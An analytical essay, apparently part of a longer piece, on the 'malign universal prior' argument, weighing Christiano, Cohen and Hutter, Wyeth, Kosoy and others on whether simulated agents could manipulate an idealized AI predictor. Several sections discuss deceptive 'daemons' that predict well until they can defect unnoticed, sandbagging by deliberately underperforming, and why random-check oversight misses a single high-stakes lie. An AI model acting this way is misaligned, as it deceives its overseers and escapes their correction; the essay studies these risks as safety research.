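The agents might also prefer a multiverse in which nobody manipulates predictions. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, one person pointed out that the agents are trying to work out what sort of program they live in, and would hate to be misled. If everyone reasons alike, an agent who decides to deceive others has in effect decided that others will deceive it, so nobody deceives anyone and the universal prior is safe to use. Someone replied that agents still gain by deceiving predictors that use the prior naively, without reasoning this way. An outer AI would be such a predictor if it used the universal prior only because its designers had written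 it in, and accepted whatever the prior predicted.

### Why a deliberation that nobody observes is exposed

If agents inside a hypothesis deliberately give a false prediction, that hypothesis loses weight when later data reveal the error. In any computable world, a predictor that uses the universal prior will eventually do as well as the best program for predicting that world. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that enough data should therefore remove the problem, because agents who sacrifice accuracy for influence lose their influence. Nobody can compute how much data would be enough, and the guarantee fails if the world reacts to the predictions, but within those limits the argument seems right.

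Suppose a malign hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the honest one and has matched it on every digit so far. The agents then lie about a digit, giving 99% to the wrong value, while the honest hypothesis gives 99% to the right one. When the right digit arrives, the malign hypothesis's odds fall by a factor of 99, from 1,000 to about 10. A second lie reduces them to about 0.1. So even with this head start, the agents can tell only one or two lies that anyone checks before they lose most of their influence over the predictions.

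A reply in the same thread pointed out that the agents can limit their lies to important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback, so no digit arrives to reduce their odds. They need to recognize such a decision, but this is easy when the question is about an infinite computer.

The 2012 design depends entirely on a prediction of this kind. No physical computer can run the defining process, so its true output will never appear in the AI's data. The AI can check predictions about the brain recordings, about what the person did after leaving the scanner and about how people generally answer moral questions. A malign hypothesis can get all of these right and still be wrong about what the person's deliberation would conclude. If the agents expected someone to review the result, they would forge a conclusion that a thoughtful person might well have reached. The AI can foresee only the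 coarse features of the real conclusion, so many false conclusions would match what it expects.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a human who spends a year in a sealed room before giving an answer. Hypotheses that predicted the answer wrongly lose weight once it arrives, but the reason for predicting it is to avoid waiting a year. If a powerful AI has spent that year pursuing a false goal, this feedback may come too late to correct it.

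Random checks, as in counterfactual oversight, work better against agents who must lie many times than against agents who need to lie only once. Suppose the system consults the real overseer on 0.001% of questions. If agents needed 100,000 lies to steal from a firm one small payment at a time, the overseer would catch one of those lies on average. Agents who needed only one lie, about the goal of a powerful AI, would have a 99.999% chance of escaping notice.

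Higher stakes also give more agents a reason to influence the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a last-resort plan, which it credits to Christiano, to use the universal prior to construct a utility function that would control the entire future. Agents in many hypotheses would want to influence this utility function, so it would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. It might still partly represent human values if the agents strike bargains across universes.

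### Can they compute what the predictor will do?

Agents inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior exactly, because it is uncomputable. As the objector in the 2024 discussion pointed out, the agents can simulate people who use a computable approximation, but then it is unclear why influencing the approximation would also let them influence the exact prior.

Even an approximation leads to a regress if it includes the agents' own world. To see what the predictor reads from them, they would have to simulate the predictor, which is computing their world, which contains the simulation, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one above it. Suppose the predictor reads what the agents write in their year 5,000, and the copy of their world inside the simulation runs at a thousandth of normal speed. They will see that moment in their year 5,000,000, much too late to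 change what they wrote. The objector added that anyone who wants useful predictions will favour fast programs, and that a program that must compute a universe before printing anything is extremely slow. On this view, the agents can influence only a prior that nobody uses, because the methods people do use give them almost no weight.

The discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* includes a way around the strict impossibility. The predictor can give equal weight to all programs of some fixed length that finish within a time limit. This makes it computable and preserves versions of the main guarantees. For example, its total loss exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most about that program's length in bits. But the agents would still be short of computing power. With programs of 100 bits, the predictor considers about $10^{30}$ of them, so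 it may do up to $10^{30}$ times as much work as any one program is allowed. Agents inside one program can't repeat all of that work, so they have to reason about the result.

To show that such reasoning can work, one person replying to the 2024 objection compared the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals the officials will trust and where the other nine are weak, without first testing those guesses on another government. Similarly, chess programs choose good moves even though they treat moves far in the future as random.

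The objector replied that some approximations fail however small the neglected part is. Only a very thin layer of air clings to an aeroplane's wing, but an engineer who ignores it will get the forces badly wrong. Agents who approximate a predictor that approximates other agents might similarly make errors that grow with each level of approximation. The person who had given the example of the experts agreed that this was the crux. They thought the errors probably don't grow like this, but weren't extremely confident.

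The objection seems weaker for the 2012 design than for predictors in general. Copying the brain recordings doesn't require knowledge of the universal prior. The agents only have to simulate our world, if our world is computable, until someone enters the scanner. They do need to understand the prior to choose which predictors are worth the effort and to judge how much weight their own world has, but rough answers to both questions might be enough.

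The outer AI can't compute the prior either. It has to estimate the prior's predictions by reasoning about which programs matter, and a weak AI might never think of programs with agents in them. The better the AI reasons, the more likely it is to work out what those agents would write, and the more influence they have over it.

### Can they know where to write?

Cohen's objection would apply even if the agents had unlimited computing power. In his model, a Turing machine does its calculations on work tapes and writes its results to an output tape that it can never read. Nothing in the agents' world depends on what is on the output tape, so they cannot learn from any experiment how the machine writes to it.

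He gave an example in which the agents already know everything else about their machine. It has two work tapes and an input tape, each showing a 0 or a 1, and it can be in any of ten internal states, which makes 80 possible situations. In each one, it writes a 0, writes a 1 or writes nothing, and the agents have no idea which. There are $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $1.5 \times 10^{38}$, so the agents are missing

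$$80 \log_2 3 \approx 127 \text{ bits}$$

of information. Intelligence can't make up for this, just as it can't help anyone to call a fair coin. The agents might discover that the machine's seventh state organizes everything in their world, but they would have no reason to think that it does the writing. A beacon that dominates their sky may have no more effect on the output than a pebble.

Cohen added that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one writes a 0. Christiano answered that this doesn't make a lie as likely to push the predictor the wrong way as the right way, because the agents send a string of digits rather than a single one. Suppose the predictor has seen 0110 and the agents want it to expect a 1 next, so they send 01101. If their machine swaps 0s and 1s, it prints 10010, and the predictor discards it because the first digit already disagrees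 with the data. If the agents guess wrong about the channel, they lose some weight, but their message doesn't have the opposite effect.

He gave a similar answer about the 127 bits. The agents can write to many output channels at once and ignore any they can't control. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely output rules, of which 950 print noise, 40 print facts from before any agents existed, and 10 print from places the agents can reach. If the agents write the message in all ten places, 1% of the rules will print it, and the agents don't need to know which rule is the real one. The other 990 rules print something unrelated to the predictor's data, and after 20 digits probably none of them still fits. Not knowing the real rule therefore reduces the probability that the agents' message is printed by a factor of 100, or a little under 7 bits.

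An ordinary hypothesis also needs an unlikely output rule. Only a minute fraction of rules read out one particular camera on one particular planet, and the camera's builders weren't trying to make it easy to find. So agents can succeed even if their best channel is very improbable, as long as it is more likely to be read out than the camera.

Cohen later accepted that he was wrong to call the agents completely ignorant. They can expect the output to be fairly simple to describe in terms of their world, so if they write a particular string of 1,000 digits somewhere, the output becomes slightly more likely to contain it. He still thought this gave them very limited and imprecise control.

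Timing is also a problem for the agents, because many simple output rules start printing as soon as the world begins, long before it contains anyone. The predictor rejects those programs before the agents can affect the output. Cohen expected most simple machines with agents in them to be like this. The agents need a rule that starts printing later, which can still be short, since "start at step $10^{100}$" is hardly longer than "start at step 0". An ordinary hypothesis needs a delay too, because its output can't start until somebody has built the camera.

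Sensible agents might still refuse to use any resources on an attempt so unlikely to succeed. Christiano suggested that they could use fewer resources on average by deciding at random whether to try. Cohen objected that this reduces the expected benefit by the same proportion. Someone who won't pay \$100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing by buying them with 1% probability, because on average they would pay \$1 for a hundredth of the benefit.

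Christiano answered that a hypothesis's influence on the prediction isn't proportional to its weight. If the malign hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, it controls 99.9% of the prediction. If the agents try to influence the prediction only half the time, the ratio falls to 500 and they still control 99.8%. If they try one time in a hundred, the ratio is 10 and they control about 91% with a hundredth of the effort. But this works only if the malign hypothesis starts far ahead and has no other rivals. If it starts with the same weight as the honest one, trying one time in a hundred cuts the agents' share from 50% to about 1%.

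## Would such a hypothesis outweigh the ordinary explanation of the data?

If a malign hypothesis and the ordinary one both reproduce every digit of the recordings, the predictor weighs them by length alone. The agents therefore control the prediction only if their program is about as short as one that describes our world and the scanner in it.

### Counting in bits

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a hypothesis that is $D$ bits shorter than its rival is ahead by odds of $2^{D}$ to 1. One bit gives 2 to 1, 10 bits give 1,024 to 1, and 20 bits give about a million to 1. Unlikely behaviour costs bits too. If the agents in a hypothesis write the right data only with probability $p$, the hypothesis pays

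$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits for it. Agents who act with a probability of 1% pay about 6.6 bits. If they started 10 bits ahead, they are now 3.4 bits ahead, and their odds have fallen from 1,024 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

The ordinary hypothesis has to specify our world's laws and starting conditions, then where in that world the recording is and how to read it as digits. Picking out one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe takes about 327 bits, and the rule for decoding the scanner's memory adds more.

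The malign hypothesis has to specify a world in which agents evolve and an output channel that they can control. It needs a few more bits because not all agents would try this. It also needs bits to specify which predictor the agents target, because they could copy the data of a vast number of predictors, and the programs in which they copied another predictor's data don't fit these recordings.

Suppose the agents chose at random among all the data in all possible worlds, favouring simple worlds as the universal prior does. Their chance of picking our recording would be about the same as the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. The weight of the hypothesis that involves them would be that chance multiplied by the weight of their own world, so it would always be lower than the weight of the ordinary hypothesis.

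### The anthropic update

But the agents only need to copy data that somebody will use to make a decision the agents care about, so they can ignore, for example, the temperature inside a random star. The bits this saves are called the anthropic update. In Christiano's 2016 post, as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes it, the agents search for places where someone makes important decisions using a version of the prior that favours the agents' own world. They weight these places by importance, pick one at random, and write out the data that someone there would see.

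Let $m$ be what the agents pay for their world, their channel and their willingness to act, and let $A$ be the anthropic update. They pay for the target what the ordinary hypothesis pays for everything, minus $A$, so

$$L_{\text{malign}} = L_{\text{ordinary}} + m - A$$

and the malign hypothesis is shorter whenever $A$ is larger than $m$. Nobody needs to know how complicated our universe is, because that cost appears on both sides.

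Suppose it takes 500 bits to specify our world and 330 to locate the recording, so the ordinary hypothesis is 830 bits long. Suppose also that, counting by weight, only one data stream in $2^{230}$ is worth copying. The agents then save 230 bits, so specifying their choice of target takes 600. If specifying their world, channel and willingness takes another 150, the malign hypothesis is 750 bits long. That is 80 bits shorter than the ordinary one, which gives odds of about $10^{24}$ to 1 in favor of the malign hypothesis.

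Real values for $m$ and $A$ are much harder to estimate, but *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* tries. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so agents would only bother with predictors whose language gives the agents' world a short program. By the essay's guess, between one universe in a million and one in a billion would qualify, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, that saves another 10 bits.

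The essay uses the Game of Life as the agents' world, which programmers have written in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. The shortest version contains about 4 bytes of information. The essay adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for an output channel, then rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. This is optimistic, since nobody has found a pattern that small that grows into intelligent life, and the essay's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Even this optimistic estimate is larger than a saving of 30 to 40 bits.

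The essay also argues for the agents from the size of the data. The data behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that fits them must be at least a million bytes long, and 16 bytes for a world with agents look trivial by comparison. The essay concedes that this reasoning may be backwards. It also seems to compare the 16 bytes with the total length of the program, when what matters is the difference in length between the two hypotheses. The ordinary hypothesis has to account for the same megabyte, and the predictor favours whichever one does so in fewer bits, even if the gap is only 20 bits in eight million.

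The location is a better source of savings. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains that the universal prior allows for observations from inside a star or a dust cloud, so the ordinary hypothesis needs extra bits to single out an inhabited planet and a sensor attached to something that thinks. Agents who want to influence decision-makers already restrict themselves to such places, so their hypothesis avoids most of these bits. Suppose our universe contains a billion civilizations, each with a thousand decisions worth influencing. Choosing one of these trillion decisions takes 40 bits, compared with 327 for an arbitrary place and time, which saves 287 bits. That would easily offset the description of the agents' world if it took 16 bytes, but not if it took 1,000. Wyeth couldn't tell which hypothesis needed fewer bits overall, though he doubted that the agents'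 physics could add many more bits than the agents saved.

The agents would give the 2012 design more than its share of attention, because an AI that will reshape a whole world based on one prediction is a high-priority target. Choosing it therefore takes fewer bits than choosing a typical predictor.

In a LessWrong discussion, one person objected that if predicting some data is useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should provide a short way to generate the data without any agents. The reply was that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is more important than other spots on Earth but no simpler to describe. If one string of data in a quadrillion is worth influencing, the hypothesis with agents saves about 50 bits compared with a plain description of the camera. But a program might be able to use importance directly, and the best-developed criticism of the malign hypothesis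 starts from that possibility.

### Cohen and Hutter's three explanations

Michael Cohen, who had debated Christiano in 2021, returned to the argument in a paper with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, disputes six arguments that AI systems that learn to imitate people would cause human extinction. One is Christiano's, which Cohen and Hutter call the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences.

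Cohen and Hutter compare three explanations of a record of human behaviour. The first describes how Earth works and where on Earth the data come from. The second describes what makes a world important and exploitable, then which of these worlds is Earth, then where on Earth the data come from. The third is the same as the second, except that it replaces the description of an important and exploitable world with a description of agents who can be expected to choose one. With the invented numbers from above, and $d$ for the cost of defining "important and exploitable", the lengths are:

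| Explanation | What the program describes first | Bits for this | Bits for picking out the recording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Our world | 500 | 330 | 830 |
| Direct sampling | What an important and exploitable world is | $d$ | 600 | $600 + d$ |
| Agents | A world whose agents look for such worlds | 150 | 600 | 750 |

The second explanation, direct sampling, gets the whole anthropic update and contains no agents who might decide to lie. It would be harmless, because it would keep predicting what really happens at the place it picked out. The explanation that involves agents must therefore outweigh direct sampling as well as the ordinary explanation. In this example, outweighing direct sampling requires $d$ to be more than 150 bits.

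Cohen and Hutter think $d$ is much smaller than the number of bits needed to specify the agents. Intelligence alone doesn't lead anyone to broadcast other people's data. The agents must also not mind the expense, the likely futility, or never being able to check whether it worked. Each condition rules out some civilizations and so adds bits.

They add that if the third explanation were simpler than the second, we should believe it about our own lives and conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been supplying our observations. This is a problem for anyone who considers the universal prior a model of good reasoning, but less so for Christiano's argument, which depends only on the prior behaving this way. People take it for granted that they are observers, so they don't ask why their experiences don't come from the middle of a dust cloud. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis has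 to account for this, and the agents provide the explanation.

Christiano's 2016 post starts from the observation that the ordinary explanation is long, partly because it has to specify where the data come from, and that this left "room for improvement". Cohen and Hutter's last criticism is that this is a mistake, because the agents have to find the same location and it's just as hard for them. The table suggests that they are right about the second and third explanations, which both use 600 bits to pick out the recording. They are wrong about the first, which has to specify the location without any help from importance. The agents therefore have an advantage over the ordinary hypothesis in specifying the location, but direct sampling has the same advantage.

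### Is a signal easier to read than a camera?

Christiano's main answer in the 2021 discussion was that a program can read a deliberate signal far more easily than a camera's record. He asked Cohen to imagine that our physics is the Game of Life. A file on a hard drive is then an arbitrary-looking arrangement of cells that drifts across the grid as the planet moves. To output this file, a program that runs the Game of Life needs a lot of extra code to find the drive, follow it and tell a magnetized patch from an unmagnetized one.

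Agents who want a program to read their message can make this machinery much shorter by writing the message where a simple rule would find it. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a plausible rule for reading a camera such that Christiano couldn't find a simpler rule for reading something a civilization controls. He granted the camera two advantages, but expected both to be small. It exists earlier in history, and less is going on around it, so a rule like "find an interesting structure and read it" has fewer structures to choose from.

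Another LessWrong commenter suggested that the signal could also mark its own beginning. The program would start reading when a short pattern, unlikely to occur naturally, appeared at a particular spot. The agents could produce the pattern whenever they were ready.

Suppose the rule for reading the camera takes 200 bits and the rule for reading the agents' signal takes 40. Cohen didn't accept that this puts the agents 160 bits ahead. The agents might send anyone's data through their channel, so they still have to specify this particular camera, and he proposed subtracting the bits needed to do that from both sides. Christiano replied that the agents can simulate Earth, notice which data go into the important prediction, and copy them, so the only extra bits they need are the logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence.

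Christiano seems right that the decoding rule adds nothing to the length of the agents' program, because the agents work the rule out for themselves. Someone who understands computers can find out what a machine is reading by tracing its cables, without a formal rule for recognizing hard drives. But a direct sampler needs a general definition of data that feed an important decision, not a description of one particular hard drive, and the general definition again has length $d$.

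So the two sides disagree about whether it takes fewer bits to define "data that someone uses for an important decision" in a formal language or to set up a simple world, wait until someone in it understands that phrase, and read what they write.

The advantage of waiting is that evolution provides the understanding without making the program longer. A formal definition has to specify what counts as a decision and what makes one important. It also has to refer to whichever version of the universal prior the decision-maker uses, even though the programming language that defines that version is unknown. Cohen defended the formal definition by pointing out that any world with advanced agents can also support general computation. Simple computations should then arise in simple worlds at least as readily as civilizations do, and he thought that searching for important data was a simple computation.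 If so, an awkward underlying language affects both approaches about equally.

### The estimates

Cohen gave numerical estimates for his side of the disagreement, leaving out the bits that even the simplest program needs because they would be the same for both explanations. He thought each range had a 50% chance of containing his estimate if he spent an hour working on it.

| What the bits pay for | Cohen's estimate | His range |
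|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't printed anything yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control a channel | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to write data from important predictors | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie when it matters | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents** | **96** | |
| **Direct sampling** | **30** | 18–100 |

A lead of 66 bits would give direct sampling odds of about $7 \times 10^{19}$ to 1, and the agents wouldn't matter. But the estimates changed during the conversation. Christiano suggested a different kind of program, one that searches many possible worlds for some pattern that agents could easily produce and reads whatever is written there. This would replace the first three rows. In reply, Cohen lowered the 40 bits for the channel to 25, which alone cut the lead to 51 bits. He also agreed that Christiano's program would save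 a significant number of bits, and guessed that a search for agents' messages and a search for important data would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

In the most favourable case for the agents within that guess, the search for messages is 15 bits shorter than direct sampling, so it takes 15 bits rather than 30. The two decisions in the table add 20, for a total of 35, which leaves direct sampling ahead by 32 to 1. But Christiano argued that a search for deliberate signals already picks out worlds in which agents have decided to send them, so it can largely skip the 15 bits for that decision. Without those 15 bits, the agents' total is 20 and they lead by 1,024 to 1.

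A few adjustments to Cohen's guesses changed the answer from near-certain safety to near-certain control, and Cohen expected to revise those guesses after an hour's thought. The estimate for willingness is one of the least certain. The 20 bits for the two decisions mean that only about one civilization in a million would both write other people's data and lie in it. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low but not totally indefensible. Cohen's 30 bits for direct sampling look low, since *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives about as many for the rules of the Game of Life alone, although the two counts may not start from the same baseline.

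More careful arithmetic may not settle the question. If someone wrote a short formal definition of an important decision, we would know that direct sampling requires a description no longer than that. But no general method can show that a program is the shortest possible, so an even shorter program for the agents might exist.

The agents could try to make up a small deficit by concentrating on fewer targets. If they aim at one predictor in 100, they gain 6.6 bits on that one and give up the other 99. Cohen noted that any particular predictor would then probably be safe, and that if different civilizations picked different targets, the gains would average out. Christiano agreed that agents who are clearly behind could take over only a tiny fraction of important predictions, but agents who are clearly ahead would control all of them.

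### A predictor that doesn't expect to be in the world

More recent work has examined why the ordinary hypothesis should be penalized so heavily for specifying the location. Wyeth argued that Solomonoff induction (prediction with the universal prior) doesn't assume it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore treats data from a robot's camera as no more likely an input than data from a random patch of space, and searches for an explanation. He compared this to the argument that a thinking person is so unlikely, compared with a rock, that a thinking God must have wanted that person to exist.

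The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar diagnosis in a review printed under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. She imagines a being whom wizards summon to save their kingdom. The being soon understands the kingdom's laws without needing simulators to explain them. But it can't explain why it is itself instead of a milkmaid or some water in the sea, until it realizes that simulators would have a reason to focus on the one whose decisions matter. Kosoy concludes that the problem doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the universal prior. A powerful predictor is vulnerable to malign hypotheses if it prefers simple explanations, can reason about distant civilizations, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Each such hypothesis needs a rule linking the world to those observations, and the malign ones win because their rule is simpler.

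In the example, a prior built on the assumption that its data come from an important predictor would shorten the ordinary hypothesis by 230 bits, the same reduction that the agents get. The ordinary hypothesis would then take 600 bits and the agents' hypothesis 750, so the agents would lose by 150 bits.

Formal work on predictors that are part of their own world does not yet settle whether such a hypothesis would outweigh the ordinary explanation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a framework for learning among other agents, includes the usual guarantee that the universal prior eventually predicts accurately, but this allows considerable manipulation before then. The predictor's total excess loss can be as large as the length of the true hypothesis, here 830 bits. The agents need only one error in which the predictor gives the truth a probability of 1%. Each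 such error loses 6.6 bits, so the guarantee allows about 125 of them.

In 2021 Christiano mentioned another formal tool, the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. He said that in a universe with such oracles, one could talk literally about agents simulating a predictor that is reasoning about them. That would help with the objection that the agents can't compute the universal prior, but it wouldn't show how many bits they need.

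An embedded prior would not deal with every version of the argument either. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai supposes that the agents' universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in its starting conditions. The agents have colonized it and run a trillion physical reconstructions of planets like ours, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. A pointer to one of these reconstructions is about as long as a pointer to a real planet, so each gets roughly the same weight as the original. Even if only one civilization in a thousand did this, there would be a billion reconstructed predictors for every real one, a lead of 30 bits. The reconstructed predictors are predictors too, so a prior based on the assumption of being a predictor gives no reason to discount them.

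Wyeth answered that such a hypothesis also has to specify when the agents interfere. Fewer than $2^{30}$ moments have a description shorter than 30 bits, so a lead of 30 bits can outweigh the ordinary hypothesis at no more than about a billion moments in all of history. A predictor that keeps receiving data will eventually learn that nobody interferes. Dai had already suggested that the agents could shut down each reconstruction after interfering and reuse the computing power for an untouched one, so that their total weight doesn't shrink. In any case, the moment when an AI first settles on its goal is likely to have a short description. Wyeth still guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the agents' success depends on so many conditions. For example, their intelligence has to evolve, since a program that defined intelligence could use the definition to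 find the predictor directly. This argument resembles Cohen and Hutter's second explanation.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the malign-prior argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. Dai's version gives this some support, because it depends mainly on how many simulated predictors there are for each real one. If Matolcsi is right, program lengths would matter less than how advanced civilizations use their computers.

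For a predictor that does use the universal prior, the count also depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different universal Turing machines, the idealized computers that run the programs, give different priors and different predictions. A program written for one machine will run on another with a translator attached, so switching machines can change the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis by at most the translator's length. But if the translators are 60 bits long in each direction, the switch could lengthen one hypothesis by up to 60 bits and shorten its rival by up to 60, enough to reverse even Cohen's original lead of 66. Real translators between programming languages are usually much longer than 60 bits.

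## Do these arguments apply to predictors built by machine learning?

Counting bits is decisive only for a predictor that weighs every program, and nobody can build one. The predictors people build are neural networks. Engineers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, run data through the network, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. This produces a single program, without a list of competing explanations of the data in which a malign hypothesis could gain influence as the others fail.

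The network can also do very little computation for each prediction. A language model with a trillion weights does roughly two trillion operations to predict one word. If it used them all to run the Game of Life, at one operation per cell, it could run a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells for about two million generations, and nobody expects a civilization to evolve in such a small world. So the network can't run the agents' world and read out their message. But it might still reason about what such agents would do, which is all that Christiano's argument requires. Language models can already write such reasoning when asked.

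That leaves two ways for agents to corrupt a trained predictor. Training might produce a network that is itself a schemer and predicts well only while this serves its purposes. Or a network that only predicts might give weight to the idea that its data come from a simulation, or that an AI wrote the text it has to continue. (Cohen and Hutter, who think imitation learning is probably safe, would expect neither to cause a catastrophe.)

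### Can the smallest circuit contain a schemer?

In a 2018 forum post, *Open question*, Christiano considered the first danger in an idealized case. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behaviour to some level of accuracy, could be a "daemon". By this he meant an agent that predicts well for reasons of its own, perhaps because it has realized that only good predictors survive, and that may later stop predicting well. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each of which computes one binary digit from a couple of others. Each gate works only once per question, so a small circuit does little computation, whereas a short program can run forever. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for the universal prior, and he attributed this to "too much compute". He suspected that the fastest way to solve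 a problem never involves a daemon.

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates and uses 900 to make predictions and 100 to work out whether predicting well is in its interests. Throughout training, the answer is yes. If we replace those 100 gates with a fixed "yes", the remaining 900 make the same predictions during training and can never decide to stop, so the original wasn't the smallest circuit that makes those predictions.

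This isn't a proof, because real circuits don't divide so neatly. The agent's reasoning could be mixed up with the predictions throughout the circuit, or scrambled cryptographically. The smaller circuit might still exist, but no efficient procedure could then produce it from the original. Christiano also admitted that nobody had a good definition of a daemon.

A commenter drew an analogy to human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for food and friendship led them to have children, so they didn't need to calculate how to have as many as possible. A small circuit might similarly save gates by pursuing useful subgoals directly, and it would keep pursuing them in new situations where they no longer helped.

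Christiano agreed that this was important and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon wants something that leads to good performance, as human appetites led people to have children. A downstream daemon wants something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, and does the task as a means to that. His argument about gates covers only downstream daemons, which use computation to decide whether to do the task. He thought upstream daemons were more likely but much easier to deal with, because designers can test the system in a wider range of situations and see where its goal differs from theirs. A downstream daemon would pass those tests and wait for a chance to defect unnoticed.

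The agents in a malign hypothesis are downstream daemons, since they copy the brain recordings only to gain control of the AI's goal. A preference for hypotheses that need less computation should therefore count against them. But upstream daemons can become downstream ones, and people who worry about upstream daemons often expect this to happen once the daemons are capable enough to recognize what their designers want.

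One reply to the post gives a counterexample in which the only agent is the person whose answers the circuit predicts. Suppose the circuit must predict what Christiano would answer after thinking for $n$ minutes, where $n$ is at most 60. The obvious design simulates sixty minutes of thought and uses a selector to pick out the answer at minute $n$. Removing the selector saves gates, but the circuit then always gives the answer from minute 60, which would normally cause errors. But if Christiano resolves never to change his answer after minute $n$ on any question that might be part of training, the circuit without the selector makes the same predictions in training and is selected because it is smaller. On later questions, the simulated Christiano can use the extra minutes however he likes, and the circuit will output whatever he decides.

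This seems more worrying for the 2012 design than the general question about daemons. Selecting for efficiency may remove agents that have no part in the task, but it can't remove the deliberator, because predicting the deliberator is the task. Later work also argued that a minimal circuit could itself do some learning and so produce a deceptive agent. In that case, the search for small circuits might not be the cause, and penalizing computation could still help.

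Real training doesn't look for the smallest circuit. Christiano didn't think the question about smallest circuits was very important in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example by reusing the same weights in many places. Engineers also fix a network's size in advance, so leaving part of it unused has no benefit. Training still puts some pressure against scheming, because capacity used for scheming can't be used to improve predictions. That pressure may be weak. As another commenter pointed out, if the best honest system gets 97% of answers right and a daemon could get 99%, the daemon can settle for 98% and use the other 1% for its own purposes from the start. Only competition from other daemons would force it to do better.

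### Predicting people with a language model

The second danger can arise even if the network contains no schemer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, January 2023) analysed it at length, using GPT-3.5 for its examples. The paper proposed treating a language model as a predictor of what people would write, and describing to it situations in which people would write something valuable, such as good research on AI alignment. Like the 2012 design, this gets the results of human thought by predicting them.

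Hubinger and colleagues discussed predicted people who notice their situation, and classed this as a minor challenge. Some real people already believe they are simulated, and an accurate model should predict that too. Problems arise only if the predicted people get evidence that the real ones would lack, and act on it. For example, someone might run a company by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice from the questions that his answers are being used to run a company, and conclude that he is in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues didn't know how he would react. They suggested that the model could stop him from noticing anything odd, because it also generates his thoughts, but this might make the prediction less accurate.

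"Minor" seems fair for a researcher at an ordinary desk, but not for a deliberator with an infinite computer. Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues point out that some things are much easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. As with the cryptographic fingerprint, a deliberator could test T by asking for these factors, then multiplying them on paper. T would pass in the defining process, but a network that can't factor the number would have to make up T's answer, which would almost certainly be wrong. If the network then predicts the multiplication correctly, the predicted deliberator will decide that the computer is fake, and may act on this. The outer AI would then adopt the conclusion of someone who came to believe something false about the defining process. The network could avoid this by skipping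 the thousand years and predicting only the conclusion, but then it would be guessing from what it knows about people in general.

Hubinger and colleagues worried more that the model would predict the wrong author. When they had GPT-3.5 write a short article about the future of AI, the model attributed the article to "an AI writer" at the end. This kind of error becomes more likely as AI systems improve. In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have come from human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a machine.

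Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance that human researchers will solve AI alignment within a year. It also gives a one-in-10,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would publish a fake solution to manipulate people. If someone prompts the model with news that a solution has appeared, the hostile explanation is 100 times as likely as the human one. The model would then imitate what the hostile AI would write. The model wouldn't have to be superintelligent for this to be dangerous, because even a rough imitation of manipulative text could mislead readers.

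The thousand-year deliberation has this problem. No human has thought about anything for a thousand years, so a prompt that presents the results must have been written by someone or something else. The most likely author is a novelist, followed by someone writing a prompt, and then a powerful AI. An outer AI that predicted the conclusion by predicting what such an author would write could predict text very well and still give the wrong answer, because that text isn't the output of the defining process.

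Hubinger and colleagues also discuss "anthropic capture", their version of the malign hypothesis, in which a predictor believes that a simulation generated its data. Whether this can happen depends on how the predictor represents the source of the data. One model might have learned that its data are web pages that a company collected over certain years. It would then never predict what a simulator would show it, because a simulator isn't the company's collection of web pages. Another might treat the source as unknown and, like the universal prior, consider any process that fits the data, including simulators.

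Hubinger and colleagues hoped that a network wouldn't use any of its capacity to represent the simulation hypothesis, because doing so doesn't improve its predictions in training. A network's ability to leave it out is probably the biggest difference from the universal prior, which includes every program. But if training produces a general method for searching through explanations, that search will include the simulation hypothesis. Today's language models have certainly been trained on text about the hypothesis and can explain it on request, so the important question is whether it affects their other predictions. Designers can't write a prompt that excludes it, because a simulator could reproduce anything the prompt describes. Hubinger and colleagues thought that being confident the hypothesis doesn't affect a network's predictions would require tools for looking inside the network.

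They also found that training doesn't show what a model would do when its own prediction affects the outcome. A model's predictions never influenced the old text it learned from, so training doesn't teach it either to account for such influence or to ignore it. A deliberator who thinks about the outer AI creates such a situation, and the designers couldn't tell from the training data whether the model would account for its influence.

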